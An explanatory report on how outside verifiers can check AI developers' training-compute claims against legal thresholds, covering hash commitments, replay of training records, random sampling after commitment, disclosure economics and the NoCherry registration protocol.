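# Who chooses which AI training records are opened: cherry-picking, random challenges and sample size

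## Training records, commitments and who chooses what is opened

Verification of AI training means checking what a company says about how it made a model, including how much computing the training took, which data went in and what methods the company used. Most of the evidence is in the company's own logs, which it rarely wants to hand over in full. An outside checker therefore sees only part of them, and somebody has to choose which part. If the company chooses, it can show its good records and hold back the bad ones. If the records are picked at random, and only after the company can no longer change them, a clean result is some evidence that the company's claims are true.

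In what follows, the developer is the party that trained the model, holds the records and makes the claim. The verifier is whoever checks the claim, such as a regulator, a hired auditor or another government under a treaty.

Many such claims concern the total compute used in training, because several laws now set compute thresholds. According to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act cover models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. (An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers.) The EU AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. A developer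 whose training run ended near one of these thresholds has an obvious motive to report a total below it.

### What a training record holds

A neural network is a long list of numbers, called its weights. To train it, the developer feeds in a small portion of the training data, called a batch, works out how the weights should change to reduce the network's errors, and changes them slightly. The developer repeats this step thousands or millions of times. The program that changes the weights, called the optimizer, usually stores some information from earlier steps, such as running averages of earlier changes. This information is called the optimizer state, and the next step depends on it as well as on the weights.

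Developers save the weights from time to time during training, and each saved copy is a checkpoint. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), a proposal for enforcing rules on large training runs, defines a "training transcript" as everything needed to retrace a run: the settings (including the random seed), the data batches in order, and the checkpoints, with optimizer state where the optimizer has one. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) notes that developers already save checkpoints routinely during large runs. Its method requires only that they also fix the data order and starting seed and store the seeds.

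A training record is one logged unit of a training run. Some records contain little detail. A compute entry, for example, might list only which chips ran, for how long, and how many operations they performed. Others contain much more. In *SciCheck* (2026), a scheme for checking deep learning runs, each record covers a short segment of training and contains the checkpoint at its start, the list of batches used, and the weights at its end. Only the more detailed kind of record lets someone else redo the work.

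This report uses one invented example throughout, in which a developer has split a training run into 10,000 records of equal size. The developer reports 9 × 10^21 operations for each record, or 9 × 10^25 in total, which is ten per cent below the American threshold of 10^26. The total is far above the European threshold, so only the claim to be below the American one is in doubt. Shavit assumes that an Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip, performs 10^15 operations per second. At that rate, one record represents about 104 days of work for a single chip, or two and a half hours for a thousand chips.

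### Why a developer opens only some records

The obvious way to check a run is to repeat it, but the first obstacle is that a full repeat takes as much computing as the original. Choi and colleagues observe that a government that did this regularly would have to spend as much on computing as all the AI developers together. Even redoing 100 of the 10,000 records in the example takes 9 × 10^23 operations, more than the 5.76 × 10^23 that Shavit lists for the entire training of the language model Chinchilla.

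Confidentiality is a separate reason to open only some records. Training data, weights and settings are what a competitor would most like to steal, and the data may include personal information. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (Berghoff, 2020), written at Germany's federal office for information security, gives intellectual property and data protection as reasons to check only parts of a run. Under the section of California's act reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a developer may black out trade secrets and security details in the documents it has to publish, provided that it keeps the full versions for five years. That provision covers published documents, not training logs, but it similarly lets the public see a part while the developer keeps the whole.

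The computation required limits how many records the verifier can redo, while confidentiality limits how many it can see. Choi and colleagues assume a trusted verifier who receives the whole transcript and redoes only a little of it. Shavit wants the verifier to see none of the raw material, and proposes running the check on a computer cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The developer supplies the data, and only the result leaves the cluster.

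Storage is a smaller problem. Shavit estimates that a single checkpoint can take up terabytes, so at one terabyte each, the 10,000 records would fill ten petabytes. *SciCheck* deals with this by drawing its sample at intervals during the run and deleting the segments not picked. This saves a lot of disk space, but nobody can go back to the deleted segments later.

### Hashes, commitments and openings

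If the developer keeps most records private, the verifier needs some assurance that the developer won't rewrite them after learning which ones the verifier wants. Cryptography provides this assurance with little computation.

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short value of fixed length, which is 32 bytes for the widely used SHA-256. The same file always produces the same value, changing a single digit produces a completely different one, and nobody knows a feasible way to find two files with the same value. Publishing the hash of a record therefore commits the developer to that record while keeping its contents mostly secret.

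A hash hides a record only if nobody can guess the record. Nobody can guess a checkpoint with billions of weights, but anyone can hash a few million plausible versions of a compute entry such as "record 512, 1,000 chips, 2.5 hours" and see which one matches. To prevent this, the developer mixes in a salt, a secret string of random bytes, before hashing. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, hash each item, then hash the result together with a 32-byte salt for that item. The salted hash is called a commitment. To open it, the developer reveals the record and the salt, and anyone can recompute the hash and compare.

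Ten thousand records make ten thousand salted hashes. A developer can simply publish the list, as in the protocol of Karamuk and colleagues, where it costs about 67 bytes per item (roughly 670 kilobytes here, which is nothing). The more common device is a Merkle tree, or hash tree, which squeezes the whole list into one value. With four records, and H standing for the hash function, it looks like this:

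```
c1 = H(salt1, record1)     c2 = H(salt2, record2)
c3 = H(salt3, record3)     c4 = H(salt4, record4)

p = H(c1, c2)              q = H(c3, c4)

root = H(p, q)
```

The developer publishes only the root. Suppose the verifier asks for record 3. The developer hands over record 3, its salt, and the two values c4 and p. The verifier computes c3 from the record and salt, q from c3 and c4, and the root from p and q, then checks that this root equals the published one. Records 1, 2 and 4 stay private. If the developer has altered even one character of record 3, then c3, q and the computed root all change. An opening is a revealed record plus the few values that tie it to the commitment. Each doubling of the number of records adds only one value like c4 or p to the opening, so for 10,000 records the verifier needs 14 such values, or 448 bytes.

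Opening record 3 exposes c4, the salted hash of its neighbour. Berghoff says values from inside such a tree leak nothing about the underlying data. That is true enough for big files, but for short compute entries only if they are salted. Berghoff also insists that the root carry an authenticated digital signature. Without one, the developer could later produce a different tree and deny having published the first.

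All the records under one commitment form the committed set. Recent designs differ in how much of the training run one set covers. *SciCheck* records one root at the end of each epoch, or pass through the training data. In *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for outsourced training, the company doing the work posts a single commitment after training and never publishes the full weights. *Training Witnesses* (2026) commits at every step, with separate values for the weights, the optimizer state and the data. More frequent commitments leave a developer less time to alter a log before it becomes fixed, but they produce a longer record to make and check. Much of the technical work in *Training Witnesses* goes into shrinking that record.

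### Replay

The verifier can test an opened thick record by replay. It loads the starting checkpoint, runs the listed batches through the stated training procedure, and compares the resulting weights with those in the record. Replay requires the optimizer state as well as the weights, for the reason given above.

When a verifier reruns recorded training steps, the end weights won't exactly match the recorded ones, because small hardware-level differences in arithmetic make the two runs drift apart. Comparing hashes of the end weights would therefore fail honest developers, so the usual test allows a tolerance. Choi and colleagues use a version from earlier work, in which the verifier measures the distance between its own end weights and the recorded ones, then divides it by the average distance the two runs moved from their common starting point. The record passes if this ratio is below an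 agreed limit. The limit has to be set by experiment, since a tight one raises false alarms and a loose one makes cheating easier.

### Three ways to select records

The challenge is the list of records that the developer has to open. There are basically three candidates for who or what writes it.

The developer can choose which training records are opened, as companies ordinarily do when they publish examples of their work. Records chosen this way are weak evidence because the developer has an incentive to leave out the bad ones.

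The verifier can choose which records to open, using judgement or warning signs. Auditors call this risk-based selection. Berghoff discusses a rule of this kind for training runs, in which the verifier favours stretches where the weights moved much further than average, since those might conceal extra steps. The paper also notes that the developer can respond by falsifying the weights at neighbouring checkpoints until the jump no longer stands out. More generally, a developer can prepare for any rule it can predict. Shavit is more hopeful about judgement, because the developer must commit before it knows which tests the verifier will run, and the verifier can build up a private collection of tests, much as nuclear inspectors keep some of their methods secret.

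The records to open can also be chosen at random after the developer has committed to them. *SciCheck* draws its segments uniformly at random, using a value that did not exist at the time of the commitment. Such a value can come from a randomness beacon, a public service that issues unpredictable random values on a fixed schedule. Random selection ignores any hunch the verifier may have about where the problems are, which is a real drawback, but every record is equally likely to be opened and the developer can't arrange its records around the draw. Using a public value also helps third parties because anyone can recompute the list, as Karamuk and colleagues stress. If the verifier chose by private judgement, everyone else would have to trust that it didn't collude with the developer.

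Mixtures are possible, for example a random sample plus a few records that looked odd.

### Matching, true, complete

If the developer in the example opens some records and they all pass, what the verifier learns depends on which of three properties it tested.

Comparing hashes shows with near certainty whether an opened record matches its commitment. A match means only that the developer has not changed the record since committing to it. Refusing to open a record on the list would be the easiest way for the developer to avoid a failed check, so Karamuk and colleagues count a refusal as a failure rather than as missing data.

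A developer can commit to a false record as easily as to an honest one. Berghoff describes the kind of false record that matters most for compute claims, in which the developer lists an ordinary number of training steps for a stretch that contained many more. Only a replay of that particular record exposes the false count, because the listed steps then fail to lead from the starting weights to the final ones. In the example, the developer has to conceal just over 10^25 operations to be above the threshold while appearing below it. If each bad record omits as much computing as it lists, that takes 1,112 bad records out of 10,000. If each omits nine times what it lists, 124 are enough, and a random sample is much less likely to include one. A successful replay supports the claim that the developer used the data it listed, but as Berghoff says, it doesn't show that nobody had tampered with the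 data beforehand.

The committed set may also be complete, meaning that the developer left out no relevant record. Our developer could commit to 10,000 true records and never log another 1,112 of the same size. Every opening would match and every replay would succeed, but the claim would still be false. Karamuk and colleagues state explicitly that their protocol shows the quality of the committed items, not that the set is complete.

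Thick records help a little here. Each segment should start where the previous one ended, so a verifier who opens two neighbouring segments can notice a gap between them. Shavit considers a developer who reports one long run as several short ones, each supposedly "initialized" at the point where the last one stopped. To let the verifier confirm where a run began, Shavit suggests requiring every run to start from weights that a known generator produces from a short seed.

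Neither check covers work done outside the main training run, and the legal totals include much of that work. California's count includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The EU's count includes generating synthetic training data, according to the European Commission's *Recital 111*. A developer could therefore log its main run perfectly and still record far less than the legal total.

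A verifier needs evidence from outside the developer's logs to find what the developer never logged. In 2023, Shavit proposed getting this evidence from the chips. An international directory would list the owner of every specialised AI chip, and the chips would store hashes of the weights in their memory at random moments. Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips and demand a training transcript to account for each hash they found. An unreported run would then leave hashes that no transcript accounts for. When Shavit made the proposal, manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the security features it requires.

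## What a developer's own selection can prove

Suppose 100 of the 10,000 records in the example are bad, and the verifier lets the developer choose which 500 to open. The developer knows which records are bad and has 9,900 clean ones to choose from, so all 500 will be clean. They would also all be clean if none of the 10,000 were bad, so the openings give the verifier no reason to favour one case over the other.

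A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favours one hypothesis over another. Here, it is the probability of the result if no record is bad, divided by its probability if 100 are. The verifier multiplies its earlier odds by this ratio to get its new odds.

| | Developer picks the 500 | Random draw picks the 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that all 500 are clean if no record is bad | 1 | 1 |
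| Chance that all 500 are clean if 100 records are bad | 1 | about 0.006 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1 | about 170 |

If the verifier initially thought the two hypotheses equally likely, the developer's selection would not change that. If a random draw of the same size contained no bad records, the verifier would put the chance that 100 records are bad at about 0.6 per cent.

The developer's openings prove that 500 records are clean, so at most 9,500 are bad. This limit is certain if the check itself works, but each further opening lowers it by only one. If each bad record hid as much computing as it listed, the developer needed 1,112 of them to stay below the American threshold by fraud. It would have to open 8,889 clean records before the verifier could rule that out, and replaying those would take about 8 × 10^25 operations, nearly nine-tenths of the reported run. If each bad record hid nine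 times what it listed, the developer would have to open 9,877, which would leave very little confidential.

The ratio is exactly 1 only because the developer knows which records are bad. Some bad records come from faults nobody has noticed, such as a corrupted log file, and the developer can't deliberately avoid those. So a clean selection is some evidence that such faults are rare, but it is no evidence about deliberate concealment, which is the main worry with a compute threshold.

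### Claims that chosen records can support

*A study in the pragmatics of persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2006) gives an example of how much the chooser's motive matters. Ten people will vote in an election, and someone who knows all their views mentions three who support candidate A. In a friendly conversation, the listener would assume the three are typical and A is likely to win. If the speaker is trying to persuade the listener that A will win, the same three names are weak evidence, because the speaker could have picked them for that purpose.

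Even the suspicious listener learns that A has at least three supporters. One good example is enough to prove that something exists or happened, no matter who picked it. A developer can use one to prove that it saved the optimizer state at a certain checkpoint, or that a certain licensed text was in one of its batches.

A developer can also prove a minimum with records it selects itself, because the operations in those records add up. If it opens 1,112 records, about a ninth of the total, and each passes a replay, the verifier knows that the run took at least 1.0008 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold. To prove that the run is under the American threshold, the developer has to account for nearly all of its records and show that there was no other work to count.

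Admissions are even stronger evidence, because a developer that wants to look good has little reason to open a record showing that it trained on data it had promised to leave out. If it opens one anyway, the verifier can usually take the record at face value. But the admission proves only what is in that record, and a developer might admit something small to make the rest of its account more believable.

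A claim that no record breaks a rule is different, because one unopened record can make it false. Unopened records can also make a claim about an average false. Suppose the developer opens 500 records, 5 per cent of the total, and their batches contain no synthetic text. If every batch is the same size, synthetic text could still make up anything from none to 95 per cent of the training data. The 500 records don't narrow that range, because a developer with plenty of synthetic text would have opened the same ones.

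### Treating silence as bad news

There is a serious argument that the developer's freedom to choose does little harm, because readers can draw conclusions from the records it leaves out. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrates this with a seller of closed boxes of apples. Each box holds between zero and 100 apples, and the seller may be vague but may not lie. If the seller promises "at least six", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven to get a better price. If the seller promises nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. The seller foresees this and therefore states the true number.

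Economists call the process unravelling. In a simple example, there are four equally common kinds of developer, with 0, 1, 2 and 3 per cent bad records. Each knows its share, can prove it for free, and wants the verifier's estimate of it to be as low as possible.

1. If all four stay silent, the verifier's best estimate for each is the average, 1.5 per cent. The developers with 0 and 1 per cent can do better by proving their true shares, so they do.
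2. Silence now comes only from the developers with 2 and 3 per cent, so the verifier's estimate for a silent developer rises to 2.5. The developer with 2 per cent therefore proves its share as well.
3. Only the developer with 3 per cent is left, and its silence tells the verifier as much as a confession would.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proves a general version, in which a salesman holds several pieces of data and can hide any of them but cannot falsify them. The salesman never has to accept an estimate of quality lower than his full data would support, because he can always show everything. Since a rational buyer's estimates are right on average and none is too low, none can be too high either, so every estimate equals what full disclosure would have produced.

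The result holds only under several conditions. The sender's statements have to be true, or easy enough to check that the sender has no incentive to lie. Disclosure has to cost nothing. The reader has to know that the sender has the information and which facts would count against the sender, and has to be suspicious enough to assume the worst. Grossman shows how restrictive "easy to check" is by noting that buyers can weigh a diamond, but a doctor who wanted to explain a contribution to ulcer research might first have to put the patient through four years of medical school. Checking a claim about a training log is much more like evaluating the ulcer research than weighing the diamond.

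Milgrom points out that the buyer in his model can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know." This is the model's most demanding condition for training records, because completeness is what a verifier of those records finds hardest to check.

The other obstacle is the loss of confidentiality. In the four-developer case, each developer could prove its share of bad records without giving anything up. A real developer has to open all 10,000 records to prove that none are bad, which gives up the confidentiality it wanted. If it opens 500 and the verifier assumes the worst about the rest, the verifier must treat 9,500 records as bad, and an honest developer with trade secrets looks no better than a dishonest one. The argument is valid, but it mostly gives the developer a reason to open everything.

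### When silence has an innocent explanation

Unravelling also stops when the reader can't tell whether the sender has anything to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why managers withhold facts, such as annual earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without hurting the business. One answer is that the manager may not have the information. Shareholders who hear nothing then can't assume the worst, because they can't tell a manager with bad news from one with no news.

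The example of the four developers shows how much this helps the bad ones. Suppose that half of all developers, whatever their true share of bad records, have no usable evidence about it, perhaps because they never kept the logs. These developers have to stay silent, and their average share is 1.5 per cent. Among the developers with evidence, those with 0 and 1 per cent still disclose. Those with 2 and 3 per cent now stay silent, because any silent developer is presumed to have the average share of the silent group, about 1.83 per cent, which is lower than their true shares.

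If only one developer in ten lacks evidence, developers gain less by staying silent. The developer with 2 per cent goes back to disclosing, and the estimate for a silent developer rises to about 2.54 per cent. The worst developer still gains a little by saying nothing. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* has a related result for senders whose interests only partly conflict with the reader's. When the reader doesn't know whether the sender is informed, truth-telling is no longer an equilibrium (a stable outcome when each side does what is best for itself).

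A developer may also stay silent because disclosure itself would harm it. Even a developer with an excellent record may withhold its log to avoid revealing how it mixes its training data, and the verifier can't distinguish it from a developer hiding a bad record.

Commitments fix part of this problem. Once the developer has committed to 10,000 records, it can hardly claim that it never had record 512. Because everyone knows that the record exists, Karamuk and colleagues can reasonably count a refusal to open it as a failure. Commitments do not reduce Dye's problem for records outside the committed set. If a developer says nothing about a second training run, the verifier cannot tell whether there was no second run or the developer is withholding it.

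### Limits on what the sender may show

A verifier may not have time to read everything the developer is willing to show. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only *k* of the salesman's *N* pieces of data. The salesman shows the *k* best, and the buyer assumes that each hidden piece is no better than the worst one shown.

Assuming that the developer shows its best records is useful when records are scored on a scale. If the developer shows the 500 records with the highest scores out of ten, and the lowest of these is a seven, then no other record scores above seven. If records can only pass or fail, and all those shown pass, the verifier learns nothing about the others, because no record can do better than pass.

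Even pass-or-fail records can be informative if a bad developer would struggle to find enough that pass. Suppose each record passes with probability 0.9 for a careful developer and 0.5 for a sloppy one. Each developer has committed to only three records and has to show two that pass.

| | Developer picks two of three | Random draw picks two of three |
|---|---|---|
| Careful developer succeeds | 0.972 | 0.81 |
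| Sloppy developer succeeds | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Success favours "careful" by | 1.9 to 1 | 3.2 to 1 |
| Failure favours "sloppy" by | 18 to 1 | 3.9 to 1 |

When the developer picks the records, success is weaker evidence and failure is much stronger evidence, because a developer that can't produce two good records out of three, even with a free choice, is very probably the sloppy one. Chosen evidence is therefore useful, but only if the quota is demanding. With 10,000 records, the sloppy developer has about 5,000 that pass, so it can easily fill a quota of 500, and the likelihood ratio returns to 1.

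The listener can also restrict which records count. In one example from Glazer and Rubinstein's 2006 paper, there are five facts, each equally likely to favour the speaker or not, and the listener wants to say yes only if at least three are favourable. The speaker can show only two. If any two favourable facts are enough, every speaker with exactly two gets a yes, and the listener is wrong in 10 of the 32 possible cases. If the listener accepts only neighbouring pairs of favourable facts (1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, or 4 and 5), the number of wrong cases falls to 5.

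Another rule does slightly better. The listener splits the facts into two groups, 1 to 3 and 4 to 5, and accepts two favourable facts only if they come from the same group. Anyone with three favourable facts must have two in one group, so no deserving speaker loses. A speaker with exactly two favourable facts succeeds for only four of the ten possible pairs, so the rule errs in 4 of the 32 possible cases. The speaker still shows two facts, but they are more informative because the speaker has less freedom in choosing them.

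These figures assume that chance decides which facts are favourable. But a developer that knew before training which groups the verifier would accept could fill one group with clean records and put the bad ones elsewhere.

### Letting the listener choose

Glazer and Rubinstein's *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (2004) studies a listener who chooses what to check. The speaker makes a claim, which may be false, and the listener can then check one fact. In one example there are three facts, each true or false with equal probability, and the listener wants to accept only if at least two are true. The speaker names two facts as true, and the listener tosses a coin to decide which of them to check.

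A speaker with two true facts always passes this test, and a speaker with none always fails. A speaker with only one true fact has to name a false one alongside it, and the coin toss exposes the lie half the time. The listener is wrong with probability 3/16. Without the coin, the best rule is to accept any speaker who can show that fact 1 or fact 2 is true, which is wrong with probability 1/4.

The coin helps more when a single fact is useless by itself. In another of their examples, a lawyer claims that two witnesses contradict each other, and the judge has time to question only one. If each testimony can take ten forms, there are 100 possible pairs, and in ten of them the witnesses agree. A lawyer whose witnesses agree can claim a contradiction only by misreporting at least one testimony. If the judge picks a witness at random, he misses the lie half the time, for an average of 5 wrong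 decisions over the 100 pairs. The judge makes at least 9 wrong decisions with any fixed rule.

But random checking isn't always better. In a third example, a speaker has a score between 0 and 1 on each of two tasks, and the listener wants to accept if the scores add up to at least 1. An undeserving speaker can report one score truthfully and inflate the other, which a random check misses half the time. The listener is wrong with probability 1/4. If the listener instead accepts whenever the speaker proves that one score is at least 2/3, the probability of error falls to 1/6. It can make sense to let the speaker present a single strong fact when that fact is good evidence about the whole.

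The 2006 paper compares its own model, in which the speaker chooses what to show, with the 2004 model, in which the listener chooses what to check. In the 2006 model, if the number of possible situations is finite, some rule without randomness serves the listener at least as well as any other rule. In the 2004 model, randomness often helps, because the speaker has to make a claim about every fact without knowing which one the listener will verify. If the listener checks according to a fixed rule, the 2004 model becomes a special case of the 2006 one, because a speaker who can foresee which claim leads to which check is in effect choosing the evidence.

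Both models put the listener in a weaker position than most real audits would. The listener checks one fact instead of hundreds and can't punish a speaker for lying. Random checks are more useful to a verifier that can impose a fine, because even a small chance of exposure may then deter a developer.

### Whether outsiders can detect the picking

In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) tested whether a verifier could recognise a suspicious selection of explanations for a model's decisions by examining it closely. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the model to decide otherwise. In their invented example, a bank tells a rejected loan applicant that she would have succeeded with a higher income and two more years of work. It could also have told her that she would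 have succeeded if she were a man. Both explanations are true, and the bank has an obvious reason to prefer the first.

The bank had said it preferred explanations with the fewest changes, which would have favoured the second explanation. Hinns and colleagues call an explanation cherry-picked if it is not the top-ranked one under the provider's own criterion. They then consider three levels of access for an auditor.

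With full access, the auditor gets the code, the model, the random seeds and the stated criterion. The provider in their experiments secretly avoided explanations that involved sex, relationship or marital status. When its stated criterion was the smallest overall change, an auditor who reran ten cases could see that some of the explanations weren't the best available. When the stated criterion was the fewest features changed, many explanations tied, and the same ten cases showed nothing wrong. Among the first 100 cases, eight gave the provider away. (Ten cases drawn at random from those 100 would miss all eight about 42 per cent of the time.)

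An auditor with partial access might have the code but not the seeds. The explanation tool searches partly at random, so a different seed can give a different explanation. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs. Both runs in a pair used the same seeds, but one could change any feature while the other could not change the sensitive ones. In 25 of the pairs, the restricted run needed fewer changes on average, so the biased explanations looked better than the unbiased ones. An auditor could not have identified the biased explanations from their quality scores.

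An auditor who sees only the explanations has almost no chance of detecting cherry-picking. If the auditor knows nothing about the model or the method, any explanation might be the top-ranked one. The exception is when a provider claims to use a very simple model but gives explanations that no such model could produce.

At every level, it is much easier to prove that the provider cherry-picked than to prove that it didn't. A single better explanation proves cherry-picking, but to rule it out the auditor must check every explanation the provider could have given. Hinns and colleagues point out that even a perfect reproduction of the stated procedure doesn't rule it out, because the provider may have tried other seeds or methods and not reported them. Replaying training records that the developer chose has the same weakness.

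Training records are in one respect easier to deal with than explanations, because a developer that has committed to 10,000 records can choose only from those, while an explanation provider can keep generating alternatives. For explanations, Hinns and colleagues recommend settling the choices in advance, for instance by requiring providers to use pre-declared seeds, rather than looking for signs of selection afterwards.

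## Drawing the sample after the records are fixed

The parties to an audit of training records can also settle their choices in advance, before anyone knows which choices would favour whom. A protocol that does this has seven steps:

1. The developer and the verifier agree which records the claim covers, what check each one has to pass, and how many the developer will open.
2. The developer commits to all the records.
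3. Somebody other than the developer registers when the commitment arrived.
4. A random value that did not exist at that time produces the challenge.
5. The developer opens the records in the challenge.
6. The verifier checks them.
7. The verifier counts every record that the developer doesn't open as a failure.

### Why the order matters

The parties first have to agree which records the claim covers and how closely a replay has to match. This step involves no cryptography and is easy to neglect. Suppose record 512 fails its replay. The developer can say that it came from an abandoned experiment if the parties never agreed which records were covered. If they never agreed how close a match must be, the developer can call the gap harmless, and a hostile verifier can call a good record bad. In *ReplayAudit* (2026), a scheme for auditing outsourced fine-tuning, the formula for the chance of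 catching a bad record holds only if, before the random value appears, the check already determines which records would fail.

The sample must be drawn after the developer has committed to its records. If the developer knew beforehand which 500 of its 10,000 records would be opened, it would need to keep only those honest and could put anything in the other 9,500. If it never committed at all, it could wait for the list and then fix any bad record on it before handing it over.

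A hash has no date on it, so the commitment alone doesn't show whether the developer made it before the random value came out. Without the third step, a developer could wait for the random value, see which records it selected, and then prepare the commitment. Every hash would match and the random value would be genuine, but the sample would be worthless. The developer's own timestamp doesn't help, because the developer can write any time it likes.

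The verifier has to keep the random sample separate from any records the developer volunteers. If 5 of 500 sampled records fail, the failure rate is 1 per cent. If the developer volunteers another 1,000 clean records and the verifier counts them too, the rate drops to a third of a per cent.

The last step, counting refusals as failures, stops the developer from hiding bad records by refusing to open them. If 100 of the 10,000 records are bad, a sample of 500 contains five of them on average. A verifier that treats unopened records as missing data lets the developer withhold those five and report 495 passes out of 495. The developer can do this whichever records are drawn, so the likelihood ratio falls from about 170 back to 1, as if the developer had picked the sample. Shavit also treats refusal as a sign of guilt, and compares it to refusing to cooperate with a financial audit.

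Counting refusals as failures also covers empty records. A developer can publish a meaningless value in place of a salted hash, and nobody can tell by looking that no record exists for it. If the draw selects that entry, the developer has nothing to open, so the entry counts as a failure.

The rule can penalise honest developers whose storage fails. If disk faults destroy five of the 10,000 records, a sample of 500 will include at least one of them about 23 per cent of the time. The parties can reduce this problem by agreeing in the first step how to treat a single missing file, for example by drawing a second, larger sample rather than immediately finding fraud. Any such allowance has to be small, because a dishonest developer could also exploit it.

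### NoCherry

Karamuk and colleagues built working software, called NoCherry, that follows this sequence. They designed it mainly for private AI benchmarks, whose owners keep the test questions secret so that developers can't train on them. This secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging the questions' quality. The paper mentions training-data provenance as another possible use, but nobody has reported applying NoCherry to training logs.

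In the 10,000-record example, the developer would sign a package containing its list of salted hashes, the number of records, the share it will open and a reference to a randomness beacon. Because the signature covers the share, the developer can't negotiate a smaller one after the draw.

The developer sends the package to several registration servers run by independent operators. The servers receive only hashes. Each one logs the arrival time by its own clock, waits for the beacon, computes which records the beacon's value selects, and signs a receipt. In one of NoCherry's two modes, a shuffle selects exactly the agreed number of records, here 500. The beacon's value and the hash of the commitment determine the shuffle, so anyone can repeat it. Anyone with the receipts and the opened records can recheck everything offline, even if the servers have shut down.

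The beacon issues a value every three seconds, and the servers must all use the same one. They don't communicate with each other, so the developer writes the number of the current beacon round, which Karamuk and colleagues call the anchor, into the commitment. The value issued two rounds later determines the sample. A server accepts the commitment only if that value is still more than a second away. Otherwise, the server must reject it and may not use a later round instead. The developer therefore has between two and five seconds after signing to reach every server.

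Karamuk and colleagues ran three servers without an anchor, staggering the commitment's arrival by up to three seconds. Each server used the next value after the commitment reached it. In 211 of 420 trials, the commitment reached some servers before a new value and others after it, so the servers used different values. In 208 of those trials, the different values also selected different records, so a developer would hold valid receipts for two different samples.

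The experimenters ran 630 trials with the anchor and made 1,890 submissions. The servers accepted 807, all of which used the right round, and no two accepting servers disagreed. More than half of the submissions failed, but in 420 of the trials the experimenters deliberately waited one to six seconds after choosing the anchor, and servers are supposed to reject late submissions. Without a deliberate wait, acceptance depended on how the submitting program determined the current round. When it queried a public relay, which often lagged behind the beacon, the servers accepted 70 per cent of submissions. When it also checked its own clock, they accepted 97 per cent.

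These results show that the software follows its own rule. All three servers ran on a local testbed, so the experiments didn't measure long-distance delays or clocks that drift apart. The paper's security arguments are sketches rather than full proofs, and Karamuk and colleagues have not yet reported measurements from real use.

Computing time is unlikely to be the obstacle. For 100,000 items, a laptop salted and listed the hashes in a fifth of a second and checked a receipt in about an eighth of a second. Hashing the records takes longer: at the laptop's speed of 400 mebibytes per second, ten petabytes of checkpoints would take about nine months. But a developer would spread that work over many machines and hash each record when saving it.

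NoCherry still requires some trust. The hash function and signatures have to be sound, and the beacon must not have enough colluding operators to control or predict its output. At least one of the required servers also has to report registration times honestly. This last assumption is the most worrying, because a signature proves only that a server reported a time, not that the time was right. A server operator colluding with the developer could register a commitment after the draw and backdate it, and the receipt would look normal.

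The verifier protects itself by deciding beforehand which servers it requires, so that cheating would require all of them to lie. Karamuk and colleagues admit that they assume something close to what they want to prove. They suggest that an outside timestamping service could later independently prove that the commitment existed before the draw.

### Repeated and abandoned draws

A developer can follow all seven steps and still cheat by repeating them. If it changes the order of its records, or just the salts, it gets a new commitment and a new random sample. It can register five commitments, look at the five samples, and show the verifier only the cleanest. Each draw is random, but the sample the verifier sees is not, because the developer chose it.

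If a single draw catches the developer with probability P, all *g* independent draws catch it with probability P^g, and it escapes at least one with probability 1 − P^g. The first two rows below come from Karamuk and colleagues, and the third applies the formula to the running example.

| Records | Opened | Bad | Chance of escape, one draw | Chance of escape, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 0.35 | 0.88 |
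| 1,000 | 100 | 50 | 0.0045 | 0.022 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 100 | about 0.006 | about 0.03 |

Hidden attempts help a developer avoid being caught most when there are few bad records. If ten of 1,000 records are bad, a developer that would probably be caught with one sample will probably avoid it by drawing five and showing the best. If 50 are bad, even the best of five samples usually contains a bad record.

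Repeated draws also undermine deterrence. Suppose a developer has one bad record, faces a 10 per cent sample and cares only about expected profit. With one draw, a penalty of nine times the gain from cheating is enough to keep it honest. If it can secretly draw five samples and choose which to submit, the verifier catches it only when the bad record appears in all five, a 1 in 100,000 chance. The penalty would then have to be 99,999 times the gain, which is larger than any plausible fine.

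NoCherry's remedy is to allow only one commitment per name. A name consists of the developer's signing key, a label for the series of audits, and a number. Once a server registers a commitment under a name, it rejects any other commitment under that name, even after deleting the first. The verifier fixes the name in advance and requires a receipt for the same commitment from every server on its list. If at least one of those servers is honest, no more than one commitment can get receipts from all of them.

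The remaining problem is that the developer can abandon a draw. The beacon is public, so the developer knows its sample a few seconds after registering, before the verifier has seen a receipt. A developer that dislikes the sample could drop the commitment, say that one of the servers was down, and ask for a new name. The excuse would be believable, because even with the better way of setting the anchor, 14 of 140 trials failed to complete at all three servers. All 14 failures occurred when the artificial gap between arrivals was 2.5 seconds or more.

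The verifier therefore asks the servers directly whether they hold a commitment that the developer signed under the agreed name. If any server does, the verifier audits that commitment, and the developer fails unless it produces a complete set of receipts and openings for it. The developer also fails if it signed two different commitments under one name. The verifier accepts a new name only if every server answers and none of them lists the old name.

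An honest developer can then fail an audit because somebody else's server broke down. Using a later beacon round to pick the sample would reduce this risk, since submissions would have more time to arrive.

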